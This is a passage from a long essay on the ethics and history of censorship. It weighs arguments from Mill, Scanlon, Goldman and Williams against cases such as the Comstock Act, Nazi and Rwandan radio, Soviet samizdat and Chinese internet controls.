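Mill's distinction survives for beliefs whose support comes partly from having withstood criticism. The Victorian Web's essay on Mill reads him this way, as making a claim about when a belief is rational. Suppose the members of the farming community start out 90 per cent sure that their pig farming is acceptable. Suppose also that if it is wrong, there is an 80 per cent chance that someone will send them a convincing objection within ten years, and that if it is acceptable, nobody will. If their post is open, there is a 2 per cent chance that the farming is wrong and no convincing objection comes (10 per cent times 20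 per cent), and a 90 per cent chance that it is acceptable and none comes. So after ten years without a convincing objection, the chance that they are wrong falls from 10 per cent to 2/92, or about 2 per cent. If the filter blocks every objection, the chance is still 10 per cent after ten years of silence.

London Bridge is different because people can go and look at it. Most moral beliefs are more like the belief about pigs. We can't inspect the wrongness of slavery, and much of our confidence that slavery is wrong comes from knowing that its defenders had every chance to make their case and made it badly. A censor who bans criticism of a moral belief therefore removes some of the evidence for it, even if the belief is true.

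The loss is smaller for a belief that people have already tested thoroughly. A community that had argued openly about pigs for fifty years could stop for one year and still be fairly confident in its view, unless something changed during that year, such as what scientists know about animal pain.

### Scanlon's principle and why he weakened it

Mill's case depends on what free discussion achieves. In "A Theory of Freedom of Expression" (1972), T. M. Scanlon looked for a limit on censorship that would hold even when censorship would do some good. Under his Millian Principle, the state may not justify a restriction by citing false beliefs or harmful acts that an argument causes only by persuading people.

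Scanlon reasoned that a legitimate government can have only the powers that its citizens could grant while still regarding themselves as equal, autonomous and rational. Autonomous people decide for themselves what to believe and which reasons to act on. They can let the state punish bank robbers but not shield them from the case for robbing banks, because they would then be relying on the state's opinion of an argument they had not heard.

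Scanlon also thought that if Ann convinces Bob that banks deserve to be robbed and Bob robs one, Bob's decision to act on his own judgment supersedes Ann's contribution. But if Ann gives him the combination to the safe, she has helped with the robbery. The class notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe this as the difference between changing someone's reasons, as a threat or a reward does, and pointing out reasons the person already has. The notes also raise the question of whether we really think the adviser is less responsible than the getaway driver. Often we don't, since a man who spends months talking a lonely teenager into an attack seems at least as guilty as a friend who lends the car.

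The principle would have protected nearly everything Southern postmasters stopped. Even Walker's *Appeal* could lead to violence only by convincing its readers that they were entitled to fight. But the principle also protects speech that most people would gladly restrict. Suppose a tobacco company's advertisements persuade people that smoking is harmless. The harm comes entirely from false beliefs and what people do because of them, so the state could not cite it as a reason to ban the advertisements.

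Scanlon came to think this was a mistake. In *Freedom of Expression and Categories of Expression* (1979), he replaced the single principle with a weighing of the interests of speakers, audiences and bystanders. An audience wants good conditions for making up its mind, and a public debate full of clever lies may not provide them. He still wanted strong protection for political speech, because governments are partisan about politics and can't be trusted to weigh these interests. In a later comment on the legal scholar Edwin Baker, Scanlon called his original theory "mistaken in important respects".

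The change helps both sides of the argument about the farmers' filter. The community can now say that blocking ten thousand tailored letters a day serves its members as an audience. But the members also have an interest in finding out that they are wrong, and a filter that keeps out every criticism of the farms works against that interest. The worry about partisan governments also applies, since pig farmers make up the council that runs the filter.

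### Goldman and the jury

The philosopher Alvin Goldman went further than Scanlon in 1991, when he defended what he called epistemic paternalism, which means controlling the evidence people see, without consulting them, so that they are more likely to reach the truth. He gave several familiar examples, including schools that leave discredited theories out of the curriculum, but his main example was the jury.

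Suppose a man on trial for burglary has two earlier convictions for it. The convictions are relevant, since people who have committed burglary are more likely than others to do it again. But the jurors may give them too much weight, or decide that he belongs in prison whatever he did this time. American federal judges may exclude relevant evidence if its value is "substantially outweighed" by dangers such as unfair prejudice or misleading the jury. If juries that never hear about the earlier convictions reach correct verdicts more often, it is hard to say what is wrong with withholding them.

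Lawyers have long found it odd to keep evidence from jurors. Dufraimont, in *Evidence Law and the Jury*, observes that truth seems most likely to emerge when people reason freely from all the available information. The usual explanation for the rules is that jurors are untrained and can't be relied on to evaluate some kinds of evidence. Peters, in *Adjudicative Speech and the First Amendment*, asks how American law can give political speech its highest protection yet so heavily restrict speech in court, where decisions can matter as much as political ones.

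Goldman is right that withholding evidence can improve people's judgment, and anyone who wants to abolish all filters has to explain why juries should hear everything. But courts have safeguards that the Index and the Southern post offices lacked. The lawyers on both sides usually know what the judge has excluded, they can argue about it beforehand, and the loser can appeal. The jurors can read whatever they like after the trial. The jury also decides a question of fact, such as whether the defendant broke into a house, so new evidence sometimes shows years later that the verdict was wrong, and lawyers can then ask whether the exclusion rules misled the jury.

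A guardian deciding what people may read about morality has no such check. Goldman's standard is whether the control makes people more likely to believe the truth, and on a disputed moral question the guardian will use his own opinion to decide what is true. Calhoun could have sincerely argued that antislavery pamphlets made white South Carolinians' beliefs about slavery less accurate.

Even in court, the people who apply the rules tend to exempt themselves. *Epistemic Exceptionalism* (Steiner-Dillon, 2019) describes how American judges often relax the rules of evidence when they decide a case without a jury, because they consider themselves more competent and objective than laypeople. Similarly, a judge who tells a jury to disregard a confession has read it himself. Perhaps training does help judges to set such evidence aside, but Milton would have recognised their assumption that they can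 safely hear what others should not.

Jurors may also notice that information is missing. *Jury Room Ruminations on Forbidden Topics* (2001) describes excluding facts as a blindfold. In a car crash case, for instance, jurors may guess whether the driver had insurance, and nobody can correct them because nobody is allowed to mention it.

### Williams on wrongs that nobody has noticed

If Mill's fourth step is correct, a community that shut out dangerous arguments would lose some understanding of its own beliefs even if its moral views were already right, but it wouldn't be hurting anyone. Williams (2015), in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, argues that no society should assume its moral views are right. By a moral catastrophe he means serious, large-scale wrongdoing for which many members of society are responsible. He thinks our society is probably committing one without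 knowing it.

Williams's first argument is inductive. Nearly every past society did terrible things that most of its members thought were fine. The Romans were proud of having given up human sacrifice, while they crucified people and owned slaves. Our evidence that we have got everything right is much the same as theirs was. Williams adds that a generation with no serious moral errors would probably have been raised by people who had very few, but his own parents grew up when people took racial segregation for granted.

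Someone could reply that modern societies have better ways of finding their mistakes, such as a free press and universal suffrage. That should make us somewhat more hopeful than the Romans could reasonably have been. But a community behind a total filter can't use this reply, because it has disabled some of the ways of finding mistakes that the reply relies on.

The other argument, which Williams calls disjunctive, rests on the number of ways to go wrong. We might be mistaken about abortion, prisons, world poverty or the treatment of animals, and on many issues we could err in either direction. Suppose we are 95 per cent confident, on each of 15 independent issues, that our practice is not catastrophic. The chance that we are right about all of them is

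0.95¹⁵ ≈ 0.46

so it is more likely than not that we are badly wrong about at least one.

The figure depends on the issues being independent. If a society with good judgment got all 15 right and one with bad judgment got all 15 wrong, the chance of a catastrophe would be only 5 per cent. If no two of the mistakes could occur together, it would be 75 per cent. Williams thinks his figure is conservative, because a full list would be much longer and some pairs of mistakes exclude each other. For example, we can't punish criminals both too harshly and too leniently. He says less about the possibility that our mistakes share a common cause, and I think this is probably a real weakness in the calculation. But even a one in ten chance of a wrong on the scale of slavery would be alarming.

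One of his examples is relevant to the farmers. Americans slaughter about a hundred million pigs a year. If a pig is only a hundredth as conscious as a human being, and the wrongness of killing is proportional to consciousness, then the slaughter is as bad as killing a million people a year.

Williams doesn't think we can deal with this by avoiding every practice that might be wrong, since avoiding one risk often means running another, and some wrongs haven't occurred to anyone yet. He wants society to find its mistakes faster and be ready to correct them. Discoveries also have to reach people who can act on them. If a scientist learns that dolphins are self-aware and a philosopher works out that killing self-aware animals is wrong, dolphins don't benefit until the news reaches the fishermen or a legislature that can regulate them.

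A total shield slows the discovery of moral mistakes. Suppose an open community has a 10 per cent chance each year of discovering its worst mistake, and a shielded one, which has only its own members' ideas, has a 2 per cent chance. On average, the open community would take 10 years to find the mistake and the shielded one would take 50, so the shielded community's victims would suffer for 40 years longer.

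Good faith does not reduce that cost, because guardians drawn from the community will probably share its blind spots. They will feel surest about blocking letters that attack beliefs nobody there has ever questioned, and those letters are the most likely to reveal a mistake that the members can't find for themselves.

Outside arguments can also lead a community into a new catastrophe. Williams says that changes made without understanding are as likely to make things worse as better. He also doubts that good ideas reliably beat bad ones in the United States, where many people reject evolution and believe that vaccines cause autism. His argument could therefore support a filter that helped people recognise good ideas. It gives much less support to a filter that blocks every challenge to their moral views, unless almost everything from outside is corrupting.

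The shield also does less harm if the members can still change their minds when it ends. If they then open the post after ten years, the correction comes at most ten years late. If they have already made their conclusions permanent, there may never be a correction. Williams gives the example of the Corwin Amendment, which Congress passed in 1861 to try to prevent a civil war. If the states had ratified it, it would have denied the federal government the power to abolish slavery and blocked later amendments on the subject. He prefers laws that expire unless people who have lived under them renew them.

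## Obscenity, propaganda and incitement in the twentieth century

From 1873 Americans could go to prison for mailing advice on contraception, and few people now think this protected anyone. In 1994 a Rwandan radio station urged its listeners to kill their Tutsi neighbours, and few people think those listeners would have lost much if someone had shut it down. A censor could have argued in both cases that the audience might believe what it was told and then do something terrible. The cases are easy to tell apart in hindsight, but an official at the time needed a basis for deciding other than whether he agreed with the speaker.

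### A test built around the weakest reader

In the 1860s Henry Scott, a fervent English Protestant, published *The Confessional Unmasked*, a pamphlet about the questions Catholic priests asked women in confession. According to EBSCO, magistrates seized 252 copies and ordered their destruction. Watson (2016) writes that Scott at first escaped the order because he had meant to insult Catholics, not to corrupt children. Alexander Cockburn, the Lord Chief Justice, restored the order in April 1868. He held that a work was obscene if it tended "to deprave and corrupt those whose minds are open to such immoral influences" and if such people might get hold of it. Lawyers call this the Hicklin test, after Regina v. Hicklin.

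Under the Hicklin test, the author's overall purpose was no defence, and a few isolated passages could condemn a whole book, as the Zurich James Joyce Foundation explains. The test limited everyone to what was safe for the reader most likely to be corrupted. The Index had at least let adults read indecent Roman poets that teachers could not read to boys, whereas under Hicklin an adult could lose a book because a boy might find it. Much of the harm that Cockburn feared lay in the reader's own "impure and libidinous" thoughts, which nobody else could observe.

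American courts used the test until 1957. That year the Supreme Court struck down a Michigan law that banned selling books to adults if the books might corrupt children. Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote that the state was proposing "to burn the house to roast the pig".

Congress passed the Comstock Act in 1873. It was named after Anthony Comstock, a New York anti-vice campaigner who helped enforce it as a Post Office agent. The Act barred obscene matter from the mail, along with anything meant to prevent conception or cause an abortion, and information about how to get such things. In 1876 a federal court fined Edward Bliss Foote, a New York doctor, for mailing a pamphlet with contraceptive advice. The Supreme Court upheld the Act in 1896 and applied the Hicklin test, according to Sacramento State's *The Hicklin case*. Congress did not remove contraception from the Act until 1971.

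The Act's ban on mailing instructions for contraception also blocked arguments in its favor, because pamphlets that explained the methods usually also argued that married couples were entitled to use them. Sermons against contraception could still be mailed. A defender of the Act could say that instructions for preventing pregnancy are no more an argument than a recipe for nerve gas is. But we restrict the recipe because everyone agrees that gassing people is wrong, whereas people disagreed about contraception.

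### What British couples did after a trial in 1877

Contraception was also taboo in Britain, although the country had no Comstock Act. *The Fruits of Philosophy*, published in 1832 by the American doctor Charles Knowlton, argued that couples had a moral right to choose the size of their families and described some crude methods of doing so. English booksellers sold small numbers of the book for about forty years without interference. Then a Bristol bookseller allegedly added obscene pictures, and the authorities prosecuted him and the publisher. In response, the secularist campaigners Charles Bradlaugh and Annie Besant printed a new edition and told the police when and where they would sell it.

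At the trial of Charles Bradlaugh and Annie Besant in London in June 1877, the Solicitor-General said that preventing conception was contrary "both to the law of God and the law of man". The jury convicted them, and the court sentenced each to six months in prison and a £200 fine, but they got the verdict overturned on a technicality. Edward Truelove, another freethinking bookseller, was less lucky and received four months in prison, according to the National Secular Society's *The Fruits of Philosophy trial*.

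The prosecution publicized the book it was meant to suppress. Newspapers that had never touched the subject could now print it as court news. Beach and Hanlon (2021), in *Culture and the Historical Fertility Transition*, searched a large digital archive of British newspapers and found almost no articles on the pair or the book from 1870 to 1876, but 1,149 that named Bradlaugh or Besant in 1877. One Devon paper complained that other journalists had spread this moral filth "upon the breakfast table of thousands of English families".

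The birth rate in England and Wales began to fall sharply in the same year. To test whether the trial contributed, Beach and Hanlon compared districts where a newspaper opened in 1875–77, in time to cover the trial, with districts where one opened in 1878–80, after it was over. Whether a town got its newspaper in 1877 or 1878 was probably close to luck, and the two sets of districts were similar on most measures. They studied 98 districts and left out London because the national press covered the trial so heavily there.

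This is the same kind of comparison as in the study of the Paris index. In simplified form:

birth rate = β × (newspapers opened 1875–77 × after trial) + district effect + region-and-period effect + controls

Each newspaper that opened in time for the trial was associated with 2.7 fewer births a year per 1,000 women of childbearing age (β = −2.7), or roughly 2 per cent. When Beach and Hanlon repeated the analysis as if the trial had happened in other years between 1872 and 1882, they found a clear effect of new newspapers on births only around 1877 and 1878. Later marriages explain at most 30 to 40 per cent of the difference, so most of it came from married couples having fewer children.

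Birth rates among families of British origin abroad changed at the same time. In Canada, the estimates imply that births in a county of wholly British origin fell by 12 to 13 per cent after 1877 relative to a county of wholly French origin. When the researchers compared women within the same county, the gap was about 4 per cent. Canada's English-language newspapers had reported the trial. Beach and Hanlon found no reports of it in Quebec's French-language papers from those years, though those papers covered Bradlaugh eagerly in the 1880s, when he refused to take a religious oath in Parliament.

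The trial can't have started the national decline in births. Charles Edward Pell pointed out in a letter to The Spectator's *The Problem of the Family* (1926) that, because pregnancy lasts nine months, a trial in the middle of 1877 came too late to affect that year's births. Pell thought better sanitation had lowered the death rate and that births had then fallen too. His objection is much weaker against the comparison between districts, since Beach and Hanlon counted only births from 1878 onwards as coming after the trial. But a local difference of 2 per cent, which was no longer statistically significant by 1883–87, is far too small to explain the national decline. Beach and Hanlon think that couples already had economic reasons to want fewer children, and that the trial weakened a norm that had held them back.

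The newspapers argued about whether contraception was moral but never described any methods. So at least part of the effect probably came from persuasion, or from readers discovering that respectable people could disagree. A smaller family isn't moral progress in itself, but most people now think that the couple should decide.

### Mail for gay readers and mail from Peking

*ONE* was a monthly magazine for gay readers, published in Los Angeles. In 1954 the city's postmaster, Otto Olesen, refused to mail several hundred copies of the October issue because he considered it obscene. A trial judge agreed. He found the short story "Sappho Remembered" obscene because it was "lustfully stimulating to the homosexual reader", and he also objected to the language of a poem and to an advertisement for a Swiss magazine.

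In *One, Incorporated v. Olesen* (1957), the judges of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit denied that they were their brothers' keepers and said they were only applying a postal regulation, "a prosaic and every day matter". They applied the Hicklin test and upheld the ban. The story at issue was about a 21-year-old woman's choice to live as a lesbian. Mezey (2009), in *One, Inc. v. Olesen (9th Cir.)*, notes that the court called it "cheap pornography" but allowed discussion of homosexuality from a scientific or historical point of view. A psychiatrist could therefore have mailed an article treating lesbianism as a disorder. It is hard to believe that any postmaster would have opened the envelope if the heroine had chosen a man.

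In January 1958 the Supreme Court reversed the decision in a single line (*One, Incorporated, v. Olesen*, 1958). The justices gave no reasons except a citation to *Roth v. United States*, a case from the previous year that had protected all ideas with "even the slightest redeeming social importance", including hateful ones. Mauro (2014), in *High Court's First Gay-Issues Ruling*, describes *One* as the justices' first decision on an issue that directly affected gay rights.

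Olesen could have made a better argument by citing crime instead of lust. In 1958 every American state still treated sex between men as a crime, so a magazine that made gay readers less ashamed might well have led some of them to break the law. By the standards of the time, that would have been a checkable harm. But the law needed changing, and people were unlikely to change it if nobody could publish anything sympathetic about the people it punished. Censors who count every illegal act as a harm therefore help keep bad laws in place as well as good ones.

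Congress used a gentler method for communist mail. Under a 1962 law, officials at 10 or 11 screening points examined unsealed mail from certain communist countries. If they judged an item to be "communist political propaganda", the Post Office held it and sent the addressee a card, which he could return within 20 days to receive the item. Otherwise, the Post Office destroyed it and assumed that he wanted nothing similar in future. Government agencies and universities received such mail without having to request it, an exemption similar to the reading licences the Church gave theologians.

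Corliss Lamont, a pamphlet publisher, refused to return the card requesting delivery of a 1963 issue of the *Peking Review* and sued. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the law that required the card. The government had argued that the card was merely an inconvenience, but Justice William O. Douglas replied that a reader should not have to make an official request for his own mail, and that the requirement was "almost certain to have a deterrent effect". A schoolteacher without tenure or an engineer with a security clearance would hesitate to ask in writing for something the government had condemned, and until March 1965 the Post Office kept a list of people who did.

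Justice William Brennan added that people who disliked this mail could already tell the Post Office to stop delivering it, so the card did nothing for them and burdened only those who might want to read it. He thought the freedom to publish achieves little without a right to receive, since a marketplace of ideas needs buyers as well as sellers. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Listeners’ Rights in the Time of Propaganda*, the decision was the first in which the Court struck down an act of Congress on First Amendment grounds.

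Most people now think that *ONE* and Knowlton were right about something, which makes it easy to see what their censors did wrong. The *Peking Review* is a better test because in 1963 it was defending a government whose policies had recently caused one of the worst famines in history, and few of its arguments are convincing today. The card was still a bad rule, because it made people afraid to read what it covered. If the farming community's council held every letter about pigs until the recipient signed for it at the village hall in front of the neighbours, hardly anyone would sign, and the council would wrongly conclude that nobody was interested.

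A label is milder still. In *Meese v. Keene* (1987), the Court, with three justices dissenting, let the government keep calling certain foreign films "political propaganda", although a California politician feared that showing them under that label would damage his reputation. A rule that makes foreign governments disclose what they have paid for is a manner rule, and a good one if the wording is neutral, but "propaganda" is not a neutral word.

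### Militant democracy

Karl Loewenstein, a German lawyer and political scientist, emigrated to the United States after Hitler took power. In 1937 he published "Militant Democracy and Fundamental Rights", which is still the standard argument for restricting movements that would abolish democracy. He thought fascism was less a set of ideas than a technique for winning power by stirring up emotion. Fascists used free elections, free assembly and a free press to gain control of the state, and then abolished all three. Loewenstein argued that a democracy that extended these freedoms to every movement was helping its enemies destroy it. He wanted democracies to fight back, even if they had to compromise their own principles for a time.

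Several European democracies had already begun to do so. Some of the measures he surveyed banned party uniforms and private militias. These were manner rules, since they applied to any party regardless of its aims. Other measures banned parties because of their aims.

Loewenstein's argument is strongest where it relies on the case for free discussion. Mill thought people could correct their mistakes as long as they could keep arguing. A vote that brings in a dictatorship may be the last one, and the voters who regret it won't be able to say so. A restriction that prevents this could leave people better able to judge arguments in ten years, even though they hear fewer now, which would make it protection rather than entrenchment.

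His claim that fascists had no arguments to refute is the weak point. Many of their supporters had reasons, often terrible ones, to do with unemployment, communism and the Treaty of Versailles. A government that decides its opponents have only emotions can excuse itself from answering them. In 1835, Amos Kendall had made much the same claim about the pictures in abolitionist pamphlets.

West Germany built the idea into its constitution, the Basic Law of 1949. Article 21 makes a party unconstitutional if it seeks to undermine or abolish the free democratic order. Under Article 18, individuals can forfeit certain rights if they use them for the same purpose. Only the Federal Constitutional Court can make either finding, which keeps the decision away from the politicians whose seats are at risk. Another article bars amendments that would abolish democracy or the protection of human dignity.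 German criminal law also punishes incitement to hatred, the display of Nazi symbols and, explicitly since 1994, Holocaust denial.

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court banned the neo-Nazi Socialist Reich Party in 1952, a year after the party won 11 per cent of the vote in Lower Saxony. In 1956 it banned the Communist Party, which had received 2.2 per cent in the last national election. The court held then that a party's aims could justify a ban even if it had little chance of achieving them. It abandoned that standard in 2017, when it refused to ban the far-right National Democratic Party because the party, though it wanted to overthrow the democratic order, was too weak to have a realistic prospect of success. By the new standard, the ban on the Communists looks like a mistake.

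Germany has remained a democracy since 1949, and defenders of these rules give them some of the credit. They may be right, but West Germans also had a long economic boom, allied troops on their soil and vivid memories of where the last dictatorship had led, and nobody can test whether democracy would have survived without Article 21.

### Hitler on the radio

There is better evidence on whether keeping extremists off the air changes how people vote. Before 1929, German radio mostly broadcast music, lectures and other cultural programmes. The Weimar government then introduced political news that favoured the government, and gave airtime to other parties but not to the Nazis or the Communists. Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933 and took over the stations. The last election with any real competition followed five weeks later.

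Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015), in *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*, used these two reversals to measure the effect of radio. They predicted signal strength in each locality from the transmitters' position and power and the terrain. They then checked whether the Nazi vote grew faster or slower where people could receive the broadcasts.

While the government controlled the programmes, the Nazis gained less ground in places with radio. They won about 18.2 per cent of the vote in September 1930, and the researchers estimate that they would have won 22.3 per cent without radio. Once Hitler controlled the programmes, radio helped the Nazis. They won 43.9 per cent in March 1933, compared with an estimated 41.0 per cent without radio. The 2.9-point difference is about a quarter of their gain since November 1932. The researchers found no effect of radio on outcomes from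 before the political broadcasts began, which suggests that places with good reception were not already unusual.

The 1930 result gives Loewenstein's followers some support, but it doesn't isolate the effect of silencing the Nazis. Listeners also heard news slanted against the party, which alone might have cost it votes. The policy kept the Nazis off the radio, a powerful channel, but voters could still read Nazi newspapers and go to Nazi rallies. Several German states had tried a stricter measure in the 1920s by banning Hitler from speaking in public, and he later drew enormous crowds.

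The March 1933 result is more worrying for anyone who wants the state to control a channel to defend democracy. The Weimar government had turned radio into a political instrument, and control of it passed to Hitler in a single day. Calhoun had warned of the same risk with the mail, that control of it might pass to people with the opposite opinions.

Radio also mattered after 1933, but its effect varied by place. Adena and colleagues found that Nazi broadcasts increased both letters to an antisemitic newspaper and deportations of Jews, which at that time often followed denunciations by ordinary Germans. The effect was strongest where antisemitism had deep roots. Where it had historically been weak, the broadcasts seem to have reduced denunciations. One measure of historical antisemitism was whether a town had attacked its Jews during the Black Death, nearly 600 years earlier. The economic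 historians Timothy Guinnane and Philip Hoffman have disputed the earlier research behind that measure, and *Reply to Guinnane and Hoffman* rejects their criticism. The dispute doesn't affect the election results, and Adena and colleagues found a similar pattern using 1924 votes for extreme nationalists as the measure. Some historians still doubt that propaganda added much to the other forces that brought Hitler to power, and an effect of three or four points is compatible with much of that doubt.

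### Hate radio in Rwanda

Hardliners from Rwanda's ruling party launched Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM) in 1993, according to The EastAfrican's *The media’s role in Genocide Against Tutsi is still contested*. During the 1994 genocide, which killed an estimated 800,000 to 1 million people, RTLM called for the extermination of the Tutsi minority.

Rwanda's hills make it possible to estimate the broadcasts' effect. A ridge between a village and a transmitter blocks the signal, while a similar village a few miles away may have a clear line of sight. Yanagizawa (2009), in *Propaganda and Conflict*, combined coverage maps with the number of people later prosecuted for genocide in each village. The estimated effects in that early draft were very large. Blattman (2010), in *Don’t believe in propaganda?*, reports that full coverage, compared with none, raised violence by civilians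 by 65 per cent and organised violence by 77 per cent.

The final version, *Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott, 2014), attributes about 51,000 perpetrators across the country to the station, or roughly 10 per cent of the violence. Some of these perpetrators lived in villages that could not receive its broadcasts, because killing by militias spread from villages that could.

In *Research casts more doubt on the assumption that ‘hate speech’ causes violence*, published by the American free-speech organisation FIRE, Danning questions whether RTLM contributed meaningfully to the violence at all. His main objection is that Yanagizawa-Drott's study measures whether people could receive the station, not whether they listened to it. The objection is fair, because if few people in a village owned a radio or chose that station, a difference between villages might have some other cause, perhaps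 one connected with the hills. Defenders of the study can reply that reception would have to be linked to violence in some other way to produce the result, and that neighbours can listen together or pass on what they heard.

Good Authority's *Rhetoric and violence in the Rwandan genocide II* discusses a different view from the political scientist Scott Straus, who thinks the broadcasts mattered only because they came in the middle of a wider campaign of violence. The two views are compatible. The same words might have moved few people in a peaceful country, and even in Rwanda about nine-tenths of the violence would have happened without them, if the estimate is right. But a tenth of a genocide is an enormous number of killings, and there would still be a case for silencing the station even if the true figure were a quarter of that. American officials considered jamming RTLM in 1994 but decided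 against it, partly because of the cost and partly because of legal objections.

In some broadcasts, the station's announcers named particular people and told listeners where those people were hiding. This was not persuasion, and Scanlon's original principle would not have protected it, just as it did not protect Ann when she gave Bob the combination to the safe.

### Danger, reply and whose interests

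RTLM urged people to join killing that was already under way in Rwanda, whereas nobody expected a reader of *ONE* or *The Fruits of Philosophy* to hurt anyone. American law now relies heavily on this difference. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), which concerned a Ku Klux Klan leader, the Supreme Court held that the state may punish advocacy of lawbreaking only if the speaker aims to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. This test is close to Mill's exception for speech to a mob outside the corn dealer's house.

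Imminence is a useful test because outsiders can check whether a harm is close. Southern officials also said that their neighbours were about to be murdered, but the abolitionist mail they objected to was addressed to ministers and merchants. In Rwanda there were bodies in the road. A restriction tied to an emergency can also end when the emergency does. If someone had jammed RTLM for three months, Hutu politicians could have gone back to making speeches in the autumn, whereas the Comstock Act's rule on contraception lasted 98 years.

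The chance to reply also matters. Readers who thought *ONE* was wicked could say so in any newspaper in America, and most newspapers would have agreed. Justice Louis Brandeis argued in 1927 that the remedy for bad speech is more speech whenever there is time for it, but a woman whose name and hiding place RTLM had just read out had no time to reply. Hitler's broadcasts before the March election were also hard to answer, because his government was arresting Communist leaders and restricting the press. Stopping a speaker who is silencing everyone else may let an audience hear more sides than before.

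The restrictions also differ in who stood to gain. Jamming RTLM would have served people who were about to die, and they would have wanted it whatever their politics. Defenders of the ban on contraceptive advice said it protected the public's morals, but that public included many women who wanted the advice. Congress had no women members in 1873, and almost no American woman could vote in congressional elections. The Post Office's treatment of *ONE* mostly spared other people the discomfort of knowing that gay readers had a magazine. When the people a rule is supposed to protect keep trying to get around it, the rule is probably serving someone else.

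These considerations don't settle every case, and militant democracy is the hardest. The judge Learned Hand proposed weighing the gravity of an evil, discounted by its improbability, and the Supreme Court used his formula in 1951 to uphold the convictions of American Communist leaders. On this approach, a 1 per cent chance of a dictatorship that kills a million people is as bad as 10,000 certain deaths, and far worse than a riot that will certainly kill ten. So a government could act years before any violence. The arithmetic is sound, but a censor can justify almost anything by claiming that the possible harm is large enough. The Church thought that a heretical book put souls at risk of hell for ever, a harm so great that the formula would justify a ban however small the risk.

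*Brandenburg* avoids this problem by making the government wait until the danger is imminent, which can be too late. Hitler spent most of his rise campaigning for votes, and by the time the danger was imminent, he controlled the police. Loewenstein wanted democracies to act much earlier, but more than six million Germans voted for the Nazis in 1930, and a ban would have meant that their votes counted only if they voted for someone else. Germans are having a similar argument about the Alternative for Germany, a far-right party with millions of voters. Its opponents say that it must be banned before it is strong enough to prevent a ban, and its supporters say that its rivals want a court to ban it because they are losing to it at the polls.

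## Censorship of dissent in the Soviet bloc and China

The Soviet government, like West Germany's, said it was defending a good political order against people who wanted to destroy it. But West Germany left the decision to an independent court, and Soviet censors answered only to the ruling party.

### Soviet censors and carbon copies

The Bolsheviks began closing hostile newspapers within days of taking power in 1917. Lenin's decree promised to lift the restrictions once the new order was secure. Instead, the government created a central censorship office in 1922, usually called Glavlit, whose staff checked nearly everything before publication. Censorship continued until a new press law abolished it in 1990.

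Officials said censorship protected citizens from hostile ideas. They argued that capitalists owned the Western press and used it to trick workers into acting against their own interests. The claim had some basis, since rich men did own many Western newspapers. But the 1936 Soviet constitution guaranteed freedom of the press only "in conformity with the interests of the working people" and in order to strengthen the socialist system. The right to publish therefore depended on what a person concluded, and a worker who decided that the system itself was harming him had no right to print that.

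Glavlit's list of forbidden subjects was secret, unlike the Church's Index, which anyone could consult. The list covered military secrets, but also crime figures, disasters and the names of disgraced politicians. Editors usually removed doubtful passages before a censor saw them. Research libraries kept banned books in closed collections, which scholars could use with a letter from their employer, much as the Church licensed theologians to read Calvin.

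Some readers got around censorship through samizdat, a Russian word for self-publishing, which meant banned writing that people copied privately and passed on. A typist would type a poem or an essay on several sheets of thin paper layered with carbon paper, then give the copies to friends, who might retype it themselves. In 1968 the physicist Andrei Sakharov, who had helped to design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, wrote an essay arguing that humanity could not survive without intellectual freedom. After the essay circulated in samizdat and appeared abroad, the government barred him from secret work.

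*A Chronicle of Current Events*, a samizdat journal that began the same year, reported searches, arrests and trials in dry, neutral language and printed corrections of its own mistakes. A reader with news was supposed to tell the person who had given him his copy, and that person would pass it back in the same way until it reached the anonymous editors. Under the Russian criminal code, anti-Soviet propaganda could bring seven years in a labour camp followed by five years of exile.

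Samizdat kept some forbidden arguments in circulation, but it reached only people who already wanted them enough to take a risk. Most Soviet citizens never held a copy, but that doesn't show whether they were afraid, uninterested or unaware that it existed.

### Western television in East Germany

East Germany is a better case to study, because most of its people could pick up West German television at home. By the 1970s the authorities had largely given up trying to stop them. The main exceptions lived in the far north-east and around Dresden, an area other East Germans called the "valley of the clueless". Both areas were too far from the Western transmitters to get a usable signal.

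Kern and Hainmueller (2009), in *Opium for the Masses*, used this accident of geography to test the common belief that foreign media undermine dictatorships. They could not simply compare viewers with non-viewers, because people who disliked the regime might have been keener to watch. So they compared places, using surveys that the East German state had kept secret. In its simplest form, the method works like this:

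effect of watching = (support where the signal reached − support where it didn't) ÷ (share watching where it reached − share watching where it didn't)

If support for the regime were 6 percentage points higher where the signal reached, and the share of people who watched were 60 percentage points higher, the estimated effect of watching would be 6 divided by 0.6, or 10 points, on average among people who watched because the signal was available. This estimate is right only if Dresden did not differ from the other places in another way that affected opinions.

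East Germans with Western television were more satisfied with life in East Germany and more supportive of its regime than those without it. Kern and Hainmueller attribute this to people watching mostly for entertainment. A family in Leipzig could watch an American soap opera in the evening, which made life under communism less dull, while a family in Dresden had only the state channels. Some respondents probably hid their real opinions from a state survey, but this would explain the difference only if people hid them more where the signal was good.

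Millions of East Germans could watch West German television every evening and did not become less loyal, which counts against the usual view that censorship keeps people loyal by hiding the alternative. This doesn't show that the arguments for democracy were weak, because many viewers may have skipped the programmes that made them. News may also have mattered at times. *Sometimes Less Is More* (2019), on East Germany in 1989, argues that censorship is likely to backfire when people can use foreign media to catch their own state media in a lie. A viewer who mostly watched soap operas in 1985 might well have compared the two countries' news in the summer of 1989, when thousands of East Germans were fleeing through Hungary.

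Crabtree, Darmofal and Kern, in *How did West German TV affect East German protests*, found no evidence that television played an important part in mobilising the protests that brought down the East German regime.

### How China censors the internet

The Chinese government says it controls the internet to protect national security, social stability and the public, including children, from harmful content. Some of what it removes is fraud and pornography, which many governments restrict. But it is hard to describe Document No. 9, an internal Communist Party directive from 2013, as child protection.

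The leaked directive told officials to resist constitutional democracy, "universal values", an independent press and criticism of the Party's history, all conclusions that the Party did not want people to reach.

China's Great Firewall, which the Ministry of Public Security has run since 2003, blocks foreign sites. In the mid-2010s these included Google, Facebook, YouTube and 9 of the world's 20 most popular news sites. Inside the country, social media companies filter keywords and delete posts, and the government can fine or close a company that deletes too little. Newspaper editors cut sensitive material before anyone orders them to, as Italian authors did under the Index.

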